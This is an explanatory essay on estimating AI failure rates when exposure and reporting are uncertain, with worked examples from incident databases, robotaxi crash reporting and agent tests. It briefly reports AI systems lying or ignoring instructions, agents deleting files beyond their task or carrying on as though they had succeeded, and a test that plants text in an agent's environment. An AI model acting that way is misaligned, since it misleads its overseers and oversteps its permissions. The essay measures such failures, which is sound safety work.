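# Estimating AI Failure Rates When Exposure Is Unknown

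## Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures a system has produced divided by the amount of use in which it could have failed. Road-safety agencies calculate deaths per mile driven, and aviation authorities calculate accidents per flight. To calculate a rate for an AI system, we need to count both its failures and its miles, conversations or tasks, but both counts are usually missing or incomplete. Most developers keep their usage figures private, few laws require anyone to report failures, and public lists of failures come mainly from the news.

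Those lists are growing quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of harms and near harms involving AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022. A second collection, belonging to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), recorded a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026.

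The number of recorded AI incidents may have risen because AI systems became more prone to fail, because people used them more, or because a larger share of failures was recorded. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimated that weekly US chatbot users grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AIID, attributes part of the rise to closer media scrutiny, as Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*. The OECD adds that incidents have shrunk as a share of all AI news, but the number of news articles doesn't measure how much people use AI. The management scholar Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that reported harms could double because of more frequent failure, better reporting, better detection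 or a doubling of deployment.

### Reports, exposure and reporting probability

One equation connects these explanations:

expected reports = λ × E × r

Here λ is the failure rate, the average number of failures per unit of exposure, and E is the exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. The reporting probability, r, is the chance that a failure appears in the record. Multiplying λ by E gives the expected number of failures, and multiplying that by r gives the expected number in the record. Mengesha and colleagues name the same three factors, as do Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. The two groups share members, and both borrow from epidemiology, where case counts have the same defects.

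A count of reports determines only the product of three quantities: the number of uses (E), the failure rate, and the fraction of failures that are reported (r). Suppose a list holds 30 reports about an AI system. An analyst thinks that people used the system between 1 million and 3 million times in the period, and that between 10% and 50% of its failures reached the list. Dividing the 30 reports by E × r gives a failure rate between 20 and 300 per million uses.

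| | r = 0.5 (60 failures) | r = 0.1 (300 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| E = 3 million uses | 20 per million | 100 per million |
| E = 1 million uses | 60 per million | 300 per million |

The 30 reports fit any rate from 20 to 300 failures per million uses. The range is fifteenfold because exposure is uncertain by a factor of three and the reporting rate by a factor of five. A published usage figure of exactly 2 million would narrow it to between 30 and 150. More reports would not narrow it if exposure and the reporting rate remained equally uncertain. For example, 3,000 reports from 100 to 300 million uses would also fit any rate from 20 to 300.

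Comparisons over time are easier, since whatever stays constant cancels out. The AIID's yearly count grew by a factor of 1.55 from 2024 to 2025. If r held steady and use tripled, the failure rate fell by about half (1.55 / 3 = 0.52). If both held steady, the rate rose by 55%. Mengesha and colleagues favour trends over absolute figures for this reason, provided the measurement method stays the same.

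A rise in recorded incidents often does not mean that harms have become more frequent. *AI Incident Roundup* listed 101 new AI Incident Database entries for August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 for May to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because reports of manipulated election media there led Atherton to work backwards through the local press. That cluster could have appeared without any change in Kosovo, and Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harms occur.

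Counts of failures by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, can jump even faster. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays a report from the news site Axios that the known total went from "dozens" to tens of thousands within days in September 2026. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm in the real world. The jump reflects a change in disclosure, and perhaps in the definition of an incident, since the agents are unlikely to have become a thousand times worse in a week.

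Reports also arrive late. Two incidents that OpenAI rated critical came to light only months afterwards, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days in the AIID data for self-driving cars. The reports that appear in a given year therefore don't match the failures that occurred in it, and dividing them by that year's use mixes two periods.

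### The two main public collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Under its guide for editors, an incident need only be an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system "is implicated". Contributors submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors merge the articles about one event into one numbered entry. Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the first half of 2026. Of the 5,866 submissions the database had received, 4,932 came from 123 named people. Entry numbers had reached 1828 by mid-November.

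The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) automatically collects its cases from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then sort the events. An "incident" is an event in which AI led, directly or indirectly, to one of a set list of harms, and a "hazard" is an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the collection. The OECD used an earlier method, described in its *Event Registry data*, until November 2024, so a trend line that crosses that date may combine counts produced by two different methods.

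Entries in either collection do not always match failures one to one. The OECD's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that resurfaces a week later can become a second incident. A single entry can also cover many failures. The Loss of Control Observatory, a British project that gathers accounts of AI systems lying or ignoring instructions, recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the June number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) covers all of them in one entry. The observatory relies on posts on X, so an incident is counted only if a user notices the behaviour, thinks it significant and writes about it publicly (Eastern Eye, 2026).

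Mengesha and colleagues ran into the problem when they searched both collections for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor yielded 77 matching entries for 2025, but three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and articles about the general trend. The AIID yielded 12 matches, but two covered whole platforms or user populations, which raised the estimated number of harms to between 10,014 and 110,025. The equation above assumes one entry per failure, so the entries need this kind of cleaning before any division.

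### Chance variation in the count

Even if λ, E and r were all known, the number of reports would vary from one period to the next by luck. The usual model for that variation is the Poisson distribution. Picture a very large number of uses, each with the same tiny chance of producing a reported failure, and none affecting any other. The number of reports then follows a Poisson distribution, which depends on a single quantity, the expected number μ. In this setting μ = λ × E × r, and the chance of exactly k reports is

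P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

where e is about 2.718 and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. The typical scatter around the expected number (the standard deviation) is the square root of μ. With 30 expected reports it is about 5.5, and the count falls between 20 and 41 about 95% of the time. A move from 30 reports one year to 36 the next needs no explanation beyond chance.

An observed count of 30 is consistent with an expected count anywhere from about 20 to 43. Allowing for this in the worked example widens the range from 20–300 to roughly 13–430 failures per million uses. The original range already spanned a factor of 15, and chance widens it by about another factor of two, so a confidence interval that covers only chance variation leaves out most of the uncertainty.

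The Poisson model fits at least one set of AI data fairly well. Abraham and colleagues found 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID over the 128 months from July 2014 to February 2025, an average of 0.586 a month. A Poisson distribution with that average predicts no incidents in 56% of months, and 57% of months in their data had none. This is a lenient test because it ignores how many incidents were recorded in the other months.

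Independence is the assumption most likely to be wrong. One faulty software update can cause a run of failures, and one widely read story can prompt a run of reports. Counts then vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. For deepfakes (realistic AI-made fakes of people), Abraham and colleagues used the related negative binomial distribution, which allows for the extra variation.

### Levels of driving automation

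Santoro calls self-driving cars the one AI domain where the missing denominator is largely not a problem, because companies must report crashes and the miles driven are on record. Even there, a crash count means little unless we know whether the person or the system was driving. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system does both, but the person must supervise throughout.

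Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems (ADS), which do the whole driving task within set conditions. A Level 3 car may still need the person to take over, a Level 4 car must be able to reach a safe stop without help, and a Level 5 car could drive anywhere a person could. Level 2 counts as driver assistance.

When a Level 2 driver-assistance system makes a mistake, an attentive driver will often correct it before anything happens. The crash rate of these cars therefore reflects the system and driver together, and is a poor measure of how often the system alone fails. Atherton's roundup for May to July 2026 puts robotaxis, delivery robots and driver-assistance systems in one group of 18 entries, so that count cannot be the numerator of any one system's failure rate.

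### Rates, totals and causes

Total harm can rise while the failure rate falls, because the expected number of failures is λ × E, the failure rate times the exposure. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million chatbot conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number of these conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the failure rate fell from 60% to 33%. The rate matters more to someone choosing whether to use a chatbot, while the total matters more to a health service planning its crisis lines.

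The estimate is rough. It rests largely on OpenAI's own figures for ChatGPT, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every other chatbot. When they allowed for error in each input, they found a probability of only 58.6% that use was growing while the rate was falling.

Neither figure shows what the AI caused. Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool mainly for its sickest patients. A bad outcome follows 50 of every 1,000 decisions made with the tool and 20 of every 1,000 made without it. The tool may have caused none of the difference and may even have prevented some deaths. Santoro notes that, however good the counting is, identifying the tool's effect requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care. The incident collections don't establish causation either, because an AI system can be "implicated" in a harm that would have happened anyway. Mengesha and colleagues add that a full account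 would subtract the harm that AI prevents by replacing other causes of harm.

### The order of the estimate

The analyst first defines the event and the unit of exposure, because a failure count and a usage figure give a rate only if they describe the same thing. The analyst then counts failures, adjusts for unrecorded ones, and estimates exposure from available proxies. In driving, disengagement reports need separate treatment because they are easily mistaken for failure counts. They record switches from automated to human driving, whether because the system failed or because the person judged a takeover necessary.

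The next step is to sort both failures and use by level of autonomy. Sampled logs and tests can sometimes supply a rate without any public list, and some risks can be compared without an exposure figure. When there are very few failures or none, Bayesian methods combine the data with earlier knowledge. Comparing the AI system with people doing the same task comes after these steps, because any error in the system's own rate carries over into the comparison. The last step is to judge which conclusions the numbers can support.

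## Choosing the event and the unit of exposure

An analyst should write down the exact question before collecting data, because the wording determines which failures and uses to count. Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard wording with four parts, which they call SORT: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. The parts fit into one sentence: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" They modeled SORT on PICO, a template doctors use to frame questions about treatments.

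The numerator of the rate is the number of risk events, and the subject and opportunity together define the exposure. The driving and chatbot questions below come from Mengesha and colleagues, and the agent question is an example in the same form.

| | Driving | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Automated vehicles (SAE Levels 3 to 5) | Conversations between US users and chatbots | Sessions with a coding agent |
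| Opportunity | Each million miles on US public roads | The user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm | The agent can delete files without asking |
| Risk event | An incident involving injury or property damage | The chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it | The agent deletes a file that the task gave it no reason to delete |
| Timeframe | Calendar year | Calendar year | Calendar month |

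Changing one part of the question can change the answer a great deal. The chatbot question behind the self-harm estimate described earlier is about conversations, but it could be about people instead. If 1,000 people each have ten such conversations, and the chatbot responds badly to each person once, it has failed in 10% of conversations and with 100% of people.

A question can also be too narrow. If the subject is teenagers and the risk event is death by suicide, an incident database will yield few full matches and many partial ones, such as incidents involving adults or attempted suicides. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the analyst should broaden the question.

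### Defining the event

Crash figures from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, show how much a comparison can depend on which event is counted. In data Waymo had published by March 2026, its cars' rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle was 0.28 per million miles, against an estimated 1.63 for human drivers in the same cities. If only airbags in the Waymo car itself count, the figures are 0.05 and 1.12. Over the same miles, Waymo's rate is about a sixth of the human rate by the first definition and less than a twentieth by the second.

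AI agents can go wrong in so many ways that defining their failures takes longer rules. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) includes instructions for reviewing records of agent sessions. The reviewer should describe what the agent did ("modified the wrong file"), not what it supposedly thought, and should accept that many sessions contain no failure. Not retrying or investigating further counts as a failure only if the record shows that the step was available and reasonable. An agent that lacks a permission has failed if it carries on as though it had succeeded, but not if it reports the problem. Without such limits, a reviewer could fault the agent in almost any session for not doing something more.

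The definition must also specify whether near misses count. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a test of 16 models, distinguishes two outcomes when an agent repeats a database change without checking. The outcome is a "duplicate effect" if the change takes effect twice and an "unverified retry" if it doesn't. A count of duplicate effects alone would partly measure how well the surrounding software blocks repeats. Task completion is also an unreliable sign that no failure occurred, since a run in this test can pass its task and still contain one of these errors.

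In some incident records, the AI did not act. The agent itself acted in 380 of the 487 records in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). In the rest, the AI was the target, a person acted on its output, or testers elicited the behaviour. Counting all 487 as harmful agent actions would overstate their number by 28%.

### How the unit changes the rate

Once the event is fixed, several units of exposure are usually reasonable. Santoro sets out three for AI in hospitals: each model output, each clinical decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and each patient encounter in which an AI system is active. In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 encounters, the AI produces 300 outputs per encounter, clinicians respond to five of its recommendations in each, and ten patients are harmed in total.

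| Unit of exposure | Amount | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Model output | 300,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| AI-assisted decision | 5,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Patient encounter | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

If an AI produces 300 outputs per patient, a vendor could truthfully advertise one harm per 30,000 outputs to a hospital where one patient in 100 is harmed. Most of those outputs stay in the background, and hospital systems can't currently trace which ones contributed to a bad outcome. Encounters are the easiest unit to approximate from existing data, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that drove the diagnosis. AI-assisted decisions are closest to where the AI affects care, but most electronic health records don't flag them. Santoro thinks better logging could close that gap. He also wants any denominator split by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average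 can hide a high rate in one group.

The usual units of exposure for agents are completed tasks, actions and hours of unattended running. The available data often determine the choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined individual tool calls (actions such as running a command) in traffic from business customers, because Anthropic had no reliable way to group the calls into sessions. Anthropic could follow whole sessions only in its own coding agent, Claude Code. A sample of tool calls over-represents customers whose agents take many small steps.

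The choice of exposure unit can reverse a ranking. If agents A and B each complete 1,000 tasks, but A works in many small steps and B in a few large ones, A can have more failures per task than B but fewer per step.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 | 10 |
| Actions | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours of unattended running | 500 | 100 |
| Failures per 1,000 actions | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Failures per 1,000 completed tasks | 40 | 10 |
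| Failures per 100 hours | 8 | 10 |

A looks 2.5 times safer per action, and B looks four times safer per task. The two rates are linked:

failures per task = failures per action × actions per task

For A this gives 0.0002 × 200 = 0.04, and for B 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01. Each of A's actions is safer, but A takes ten times as many to do the same work. Someone who wants the 1,000 tasks done should prefer B, all else being equal. The rate per action is more useful to an engineer designing a check that runs before every action, and the rate per hour is more useful to a manager deciding how many people should watch the agents.

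Hours are the hardest of these units to use consistently. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026), a proposal for measuring how organisations use AI, counts only the time an agent is actively running, since an agent left open overnight may do nothing. Even active time depends on speed. If A split its work between two copies running side by side and finished in 250 hours, its rate would double to 16 failures per 100 hours with no change in its behaviour. Long runs also add disproportionately to the total. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, or over 60 times the median.

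"Per task" also needs a definition. If an agent abandons half its tasks, its failure rate per completed task is twice its failure rate per attempted task.

### Counting only the opportunities for harm

The denominator should include only uses in which the harm could have happened. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Suppose an agent takes a million actions with that mix and makes 40 irreversible mistakes. The rate over all actions is 40 per million, but the rate over the roughly 8,000 irreversible actions is 5 per 1,000, which is 125 times higher. If users then asked for many more harmless file searches, the rate over all actions would fall even though the agent was no more careful.

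The mix of tasks has the same effect in tests. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) reports an exploratory set of 224 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, five of which caused damage, all on the same task. The damage rate was about 2% over all runs and 16% (5 of 32) on that task. The 2% depends on how many harmless tasks the testers happened to include. Narrowing the exposure avoids this problem, but an analyst who does so after seeing where the failures fell can turn a chance cluster into an alarming rate, which is another reason to write the question first.

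Testers can record opportunities for failure directly. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* plants text in an agent's working environment and logs whether each piece reached the agent. If a piece reaches the agent in only 40 of 100 runs and causes 10 failures, the failure rate per exposure is 25%, not 10%.

Opportunities are harder to count outside the laboratory. For deepfake scams, Mengesha and colleagues could find the number of US adults online, about 249 million and stable since 2023, but not the number of scam attempts. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose by half from 2024 to 2025. Dividing them by the number of internet users would show that the risk per person also rose by half, but not whether each attempt had become more likely to succeed. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the trend.

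Waymo's failures to stop for school buses show why encounters can be a better denominator than miles. US law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and in 2025 Waymo cars repeatedly drove past such buses. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation that October, when the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. On nearly all of those miles, including every mile driven at night or in the school holidays, the cars had no chance to make this mistake. In a letter to Waymo that December, NHTSA (2025) defined the event as passing a school bus that is preparing to load or unload, doing so, or just finishing, or that has its stop arm out. It then asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus.

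The School Transportation News column *Intersection of autonomous vehicles and school buses* divided violations by vehicles instead. Waymo had 25 violations in Austin, Texas, from a fleet of just over 100 cars, or about one for every four cars. Other vehicles in the area had one for every 263, so Waymo's rate by this measure was 65 times as high. But a robotaxi drives for much of the day, while many private cars sit parked. If the average Waymo car met 65 times as many stopped buses as the average Austin car, the two would be equally likely to pass any given bus illegally. A vehicle count is useful for deciding how many vehicles a remedy must cover. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) put the number at 2,895 when NHTSA opened a recall query that November.

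Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country (Education Week, 2026). School bus encounters are the right kind of unit, but dividing the Austin violations by a national count would make the Austin rate look too low.

Often only the operator can count opportunities, and the system's errors may distort the count. If a car doesn't recognise a school bus, for example, its log may not record the encounter. A rate per opportunity also doesn't reflect how well a system avoids risky situations. A robotaxi that avoided schools at the end of the day would pass fewer buses, yet its rate per encounter could stay the same, so it helps to report how often opportunities arise alongside the rate.

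### Checking data gathered for another purpose

Much of the public data on AI failures comes from companies' reports to regulators, who collect them to spot problems, not to compare systems. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose that anyone reusing such data first write an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. The analyst starts from the claim and asks what evidence it requires. The paper describes four mismatches that can break the connection: construct, exposure, domain, and capture and governance.

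Someone might claim that company X's robotaxis are safer than company Y's, based on the crash reports that both companies file under the Standing General Order (SGO), a US order that requires named companies to report certain crashes.

A construct mismatch arises when the recorded event does not measure the ability in question. A robotaxi can be in a reportable crash because another driver hit it at a red light, so fewer reports don't necessarily mean better driving. Disengagements are an even worse measure, because they partly reflect how cautious the person in the car is. The exposure mismatch is more obvious, since the crash-reporting order collects crashes without the corresponding miles driven.

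Knowing how many miles each car drove would not remove a domain mismatch. If X drives in dry, quiet suburbs and Y in a crowded city centre, their rates per mile reflect the places as well as the cars. The data might support a claim about how X performs in its suburbs, but not a general ranking of X and Y.

Capture mismatch concerns how events get into the data. One company's sensors may detect every light bump, while another company learns of some only through complaints. Several reports may also describe the same crash. In its school-bus letter, for example, NHTSA tells Waymo to count a crash that led to both a complaint and a field report as three items: a crash report, a field report and a complaint. This works for an investigator who wants every document, but a researcher who treated the total as the number of crashes would count this one three times.

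Lin and colleagues pair capture with governance, meaning who controls the evidence. The operator usually has the best exposure data and an interest in the result. Waymo's researchers could compare 7.14 million driverless miles with human driving because they had the company's own mileage. Lin and colleagues would let operators take part, since excluding them would often make a good comparison impossible, but ask for open definitions and methods, outside audits and, where feasible, independent replication. They also want developers to decide what to log before release, because missing exposure data may be impossible to recover later.

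The contract is a checklist and gives no formula for calculating a rate from flawed data. Suppose X and Y both have 10 reportable crashes per million miles, but X reports 90% of its crashes and Y reports 45%. The public figures will be 9 and 4.5, and Y will look twice as safe. An analyst who follows the contract should notice that the two companies detect crashes differently, but the contract does not supply the percentages or show how much to widen the range when they are unknown. It also sets no threshold for how large a mismatch can be before a comparison becomes worthless, and some mismatch is unavoidable because no two companies drive exactly the same roads. Lin and colleagues call the contract conceptual and do not settle how well it applies to AI outside driving.

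## Counting failures when many go unreported

An analyst needs the reporting probability, r, to estimate how many failures occurred from a list of reported ones. This probability depends on how failures are noticed and reported. A company may have to tell a regulator, a journalist may have to write a story, or a log may have to survive the fault it was meant to record. Self-driving car failures appear in both company reports and news-based collections, so comparing the two can help show what each misses.

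### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

The SGO applies only to the manufacturers and operators it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Private owners and unnamed companies don't have to report crashes under it. A named company must report a crash on a public road if it was serious enough and an automated or Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A car can be involved in a crash without touching anything, for example if it brakes sharply and allegedly makes another car hit a third. Near misses don't count, so a Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus without hitting anyone would not appear in the data.

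NHTSA defends the 30-second window because handing control to a driver takes time and drivers can be confused about who is in control. Without the window, crashes in which the system switched off just before impact would go unrecorded. But the window also brings in crashes in which a person had been driving for 20 seconds or more. An SGO count therefore covers crashes that happened during or soon after use of the system, whether or not the system made an error.

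The seriousness thresholds changed on 16 June 2025, when the order's third amendment took effect. The current rules are as follows.

| Most serious feature of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within five days | No report |
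| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Lesser damage, and the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |
| Lesser damage, and another vehicle hit the car | No report | No report |

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explain that before the amendment, companies had to report every crash of an automated vehicle and any Level 2 crash that ended in a tow-away. They had one day to report the most serious crashes, and now have five. A vehicle's manufacturer and its operator might both report the same crash, but now one report is enough unless the two hold different information.

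These changes can lower the count without any change in safety. Suppose a company reported 100 Level 2 crashes a month under the old rules, 30 of them only because a vehicle was towed. The same driving would produce 70 reports under the new rules. To compare counts from before and after June 2025, an analyst should first remove the older reports that would no longer qualify.

The order is still in its 2025 form. The Office of Management and Budget, which must approve federal data collections, last approved this one in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA asked for three more years in May 2026. Many of the 14 comments it had received proposed changes, but NHTSA kept the rules as they were and said it planned to write the order into federal regulations.

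Even a complete set of reports needs cleaning. NHTSA expects 9,574 submissions a year, including 445 updates to earlier reports. The other 9,129 are first reports, 5,425 on automated vehicles and 3,704 on Level 2 vehicles, but two companies may report the same crash. The public files include an identifier for grouping reports of the same crash, but it can be missing or wrong if a company enters the vehicle's number incorrectly. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as automated ones, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order. If the company did not state the type of system, the crash is in a separate file, which is easy to overlook.

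Level 2 systems are on millions of vehicles, yet NHTSA expects fewer reports about them than about automated vehicles. One reason is that nearly half of the automated-vehicle reports (2,615) concern lesser crashes that Level 2 manufacturers need not report. Another is that companies learn of different shares of their crashes. Automated vehicles usually carry many sensors and send data back to the company. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, and the manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner gets in touch and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA points out that a company with better data links may report more crashes than its rivals simply because it learns of more. NHTSA's reporting order also doesn't collect mileage.

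Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, gave NHTSA two examples of fatal crashes that Ford learned of late, both involving BlueCruise, its Level 2 system. Ford learned of a crash in San Antonio two weeks afterwards from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month afterwards from federal investigators. Ford was collecting data from its cars at the time, but had not designed its data-collection programs to send crash data. If Ford heard about deaths weeks late and from outside sources, it could easily never hear about a crash that only set off an airbag.

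Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to look for crashes if their cars can send them data. NHTSA replied that a company already has "notice" of a crash if it hears about it from any source, including news stories and lawsuits. But that definition doesn't require companies to look for crashes, so the count of reported crashes is best read as a minimum, especially for Level 2 systems.

### News counts against mandatory reports

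Few other uses of AI have a public list of this kind. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, but Mengesha and colleagues note that the authorities need not publish the reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the largest AI developers, don't require publication either. Most counts of AI failures therefore come from collections based on news reports.

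Abraham and colleagues tested one of these collections, the AIID, against mandatory reports. California requires every company that tests automated vehicles on public roads to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared monthly counts of these collisions with monthly counts of self-driving incidents in the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. (They give the length as 85 months, although those dates span 74.) The AIID never had more than four incidents in a month, while the DMV recorded as many as 22 collisions.

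The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall in perfect step and 0 means no linear relationship. The square of that is 0.015, so a linear relationship with one series accounts for only 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late news coverage does not explain the weak correlation. When Abraham and colleagues shifted one series by up to six months in either direction, the highest correlation was 0.199, at a lag of two months, which was not statistically significant.

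They also used each list to sort the months into six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of the counts. The two lists gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest improvement possible:

kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Some of the disagreement was unavoidable, because the AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months and the DMV had at least one collision in all of them. The phases matched in 13 of the remaining 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

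The two lists can even move in opposite directions. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the DMV record fell almost to zero, but media coverage surged and the AIID series rose slightly over the next six months.

An analyst therefore can't use monthly AIID counts to track collisions in California. The test does not show what share of the collisions the AIID missed, because it compared monthly totals rather than matching individual events. The lists also differ in scope. The AIID series includes near misses, incidents outside California, Teslas under human supervision and an entry about allegedly misleading claims for Tesla's software. The California list has only collisions, many of them too minor to make the news. With such different contents, the two lists might have a low correlation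 even if both were complete.

Small numbers weaken the correlation further. Suppose the news list were a random 10% sample of the California list. If collisions varied from month to month only by chance, the expected correlation would be the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32. Changes in the underlying collision rate would raise it. So a sparse list can follow the full record poorly even when it is unbiased, although the actual correlation of 0.123 is lower still.

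### Late reports and missing kinds of harm

The average reporting delay in the AIID's self-driving data is 170 days, largely because a few reports arrived very late. About 95% of the reports arrived within six months. For deepfake incidents since 2021, the median delay was one day. The most recent months in a collection look safer than they were because some of their incidents have not been reported yet.

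Epidemiologists correct for reporting delays with "nowcasting", which divides a recent count by the share of cases normally reported by that point. If 60% of incidents reach a list within a month, six incidents known after a month suggest a final count of ten. The correction assumes that future delays will resemble past ones, and the past record may leave out the longest delays. Abraham and colleagues, for example, discarded any delay of more than five years as invalid. More importantly, nowcasting adds only the incidents that will eventually be reported, so the estimate still omits those that never will be.

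Some kinds of harm are much less likely to be reported than others. News coverage favours harm that is sudden, dramatic and easy to document. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC (another public collection of AI incidents and controversies) and 47 from the AIID. The most common specific harm to a child was sexualisation, with 316 incidents, often involving fake nude images. Addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79 incidents, and desensitisation for none.

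Jiao and colleagues warn that this ranking reflects what becomes public. A fake image can lead to a police report or a school investigation, but a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce a reportable event. In one of their cases, a 14-year-old formed an attachment to a chatbot over several months and then died by suicide. Their dataset codes each harm by its reported outcome, so it classifies this case by the death.

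Unequal reporting can reverse the ranking of two harms. Suppose 1 in 100 cases of sexualisation reached the record, but only 1 in 10,000 cases of compulsive use. The 316 and 79 incidents would then represent 31,600 and 790,000 cases, so compulsive use would be 25 times as common as sexualisation despite having a quarter as many reports. These probabilities are invented, but nothing in the dataset rules them out. An analyst should therefore choose a separate r for each kind of harm.

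The chance that a failure is reported also depends on which company is involved and who is looking. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, one independent research site supplied more records than any other source, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes were more visible than others. A company can therefore rise in a ranking by reported failures because it is more open.

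### Estimating the total from two lists

If two lists cover the same kind of failure, their overlap can show how many failures both missed. This method is called capture–recapture because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what fraction of a second catch is marked.

Suppose list A has 40 incidents, list B has 30, and 10 appear on both. List A contains 10 of the 30 incidents on list B, or one third. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A should contain about a third of those too, so the total is about three times 40, or 120. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

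N = (n₁ × n₂) / m = (40 × 30) / 10 = 120

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of incidents on both. Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 10 = 60 different incidents, so the estimate implies that another 60 are on neither. The estimated probability that an incident is reported is 33% for list A (10 of B's 30) and 25% for list B (10 of A's 40).

The simple formula tends to give too high a total when the overlap is small, and it fails altogether when there is no overlap, because it would divide by zero. Chapman's version corrects for this:

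N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (41 × 31) / 11 − 1 ≈ 115

The standard error, a measure of how far chance might move the estimate, comes from a companion formula:

√[ (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)) ] = √(762,600 / 1,452) ≈ 23

The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, is roughly 70 to 159. It accounts only for chance variation and is valid only if the method's assumptions hold. Both lists must cover the same events, places and dates, and the analyst must match their entries correctly. Being on one list must not change an incident's chance of being on the other.

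Matching matters because the estimate depends on the overlap. If the analyst missed five of the ten true matches because the reports were worded differently, the simple estimate would double to 240. If the analyst found all ten but also wrongly matched five pairs of separate incidents, it would fall to 80. Matching is difficult with SGO data because the public files give the month of a crash but not the day, withhold part of the vehicle's identification number, and may omit the description, which companies can keep confidential.

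### Why two news-based lists give too low a total

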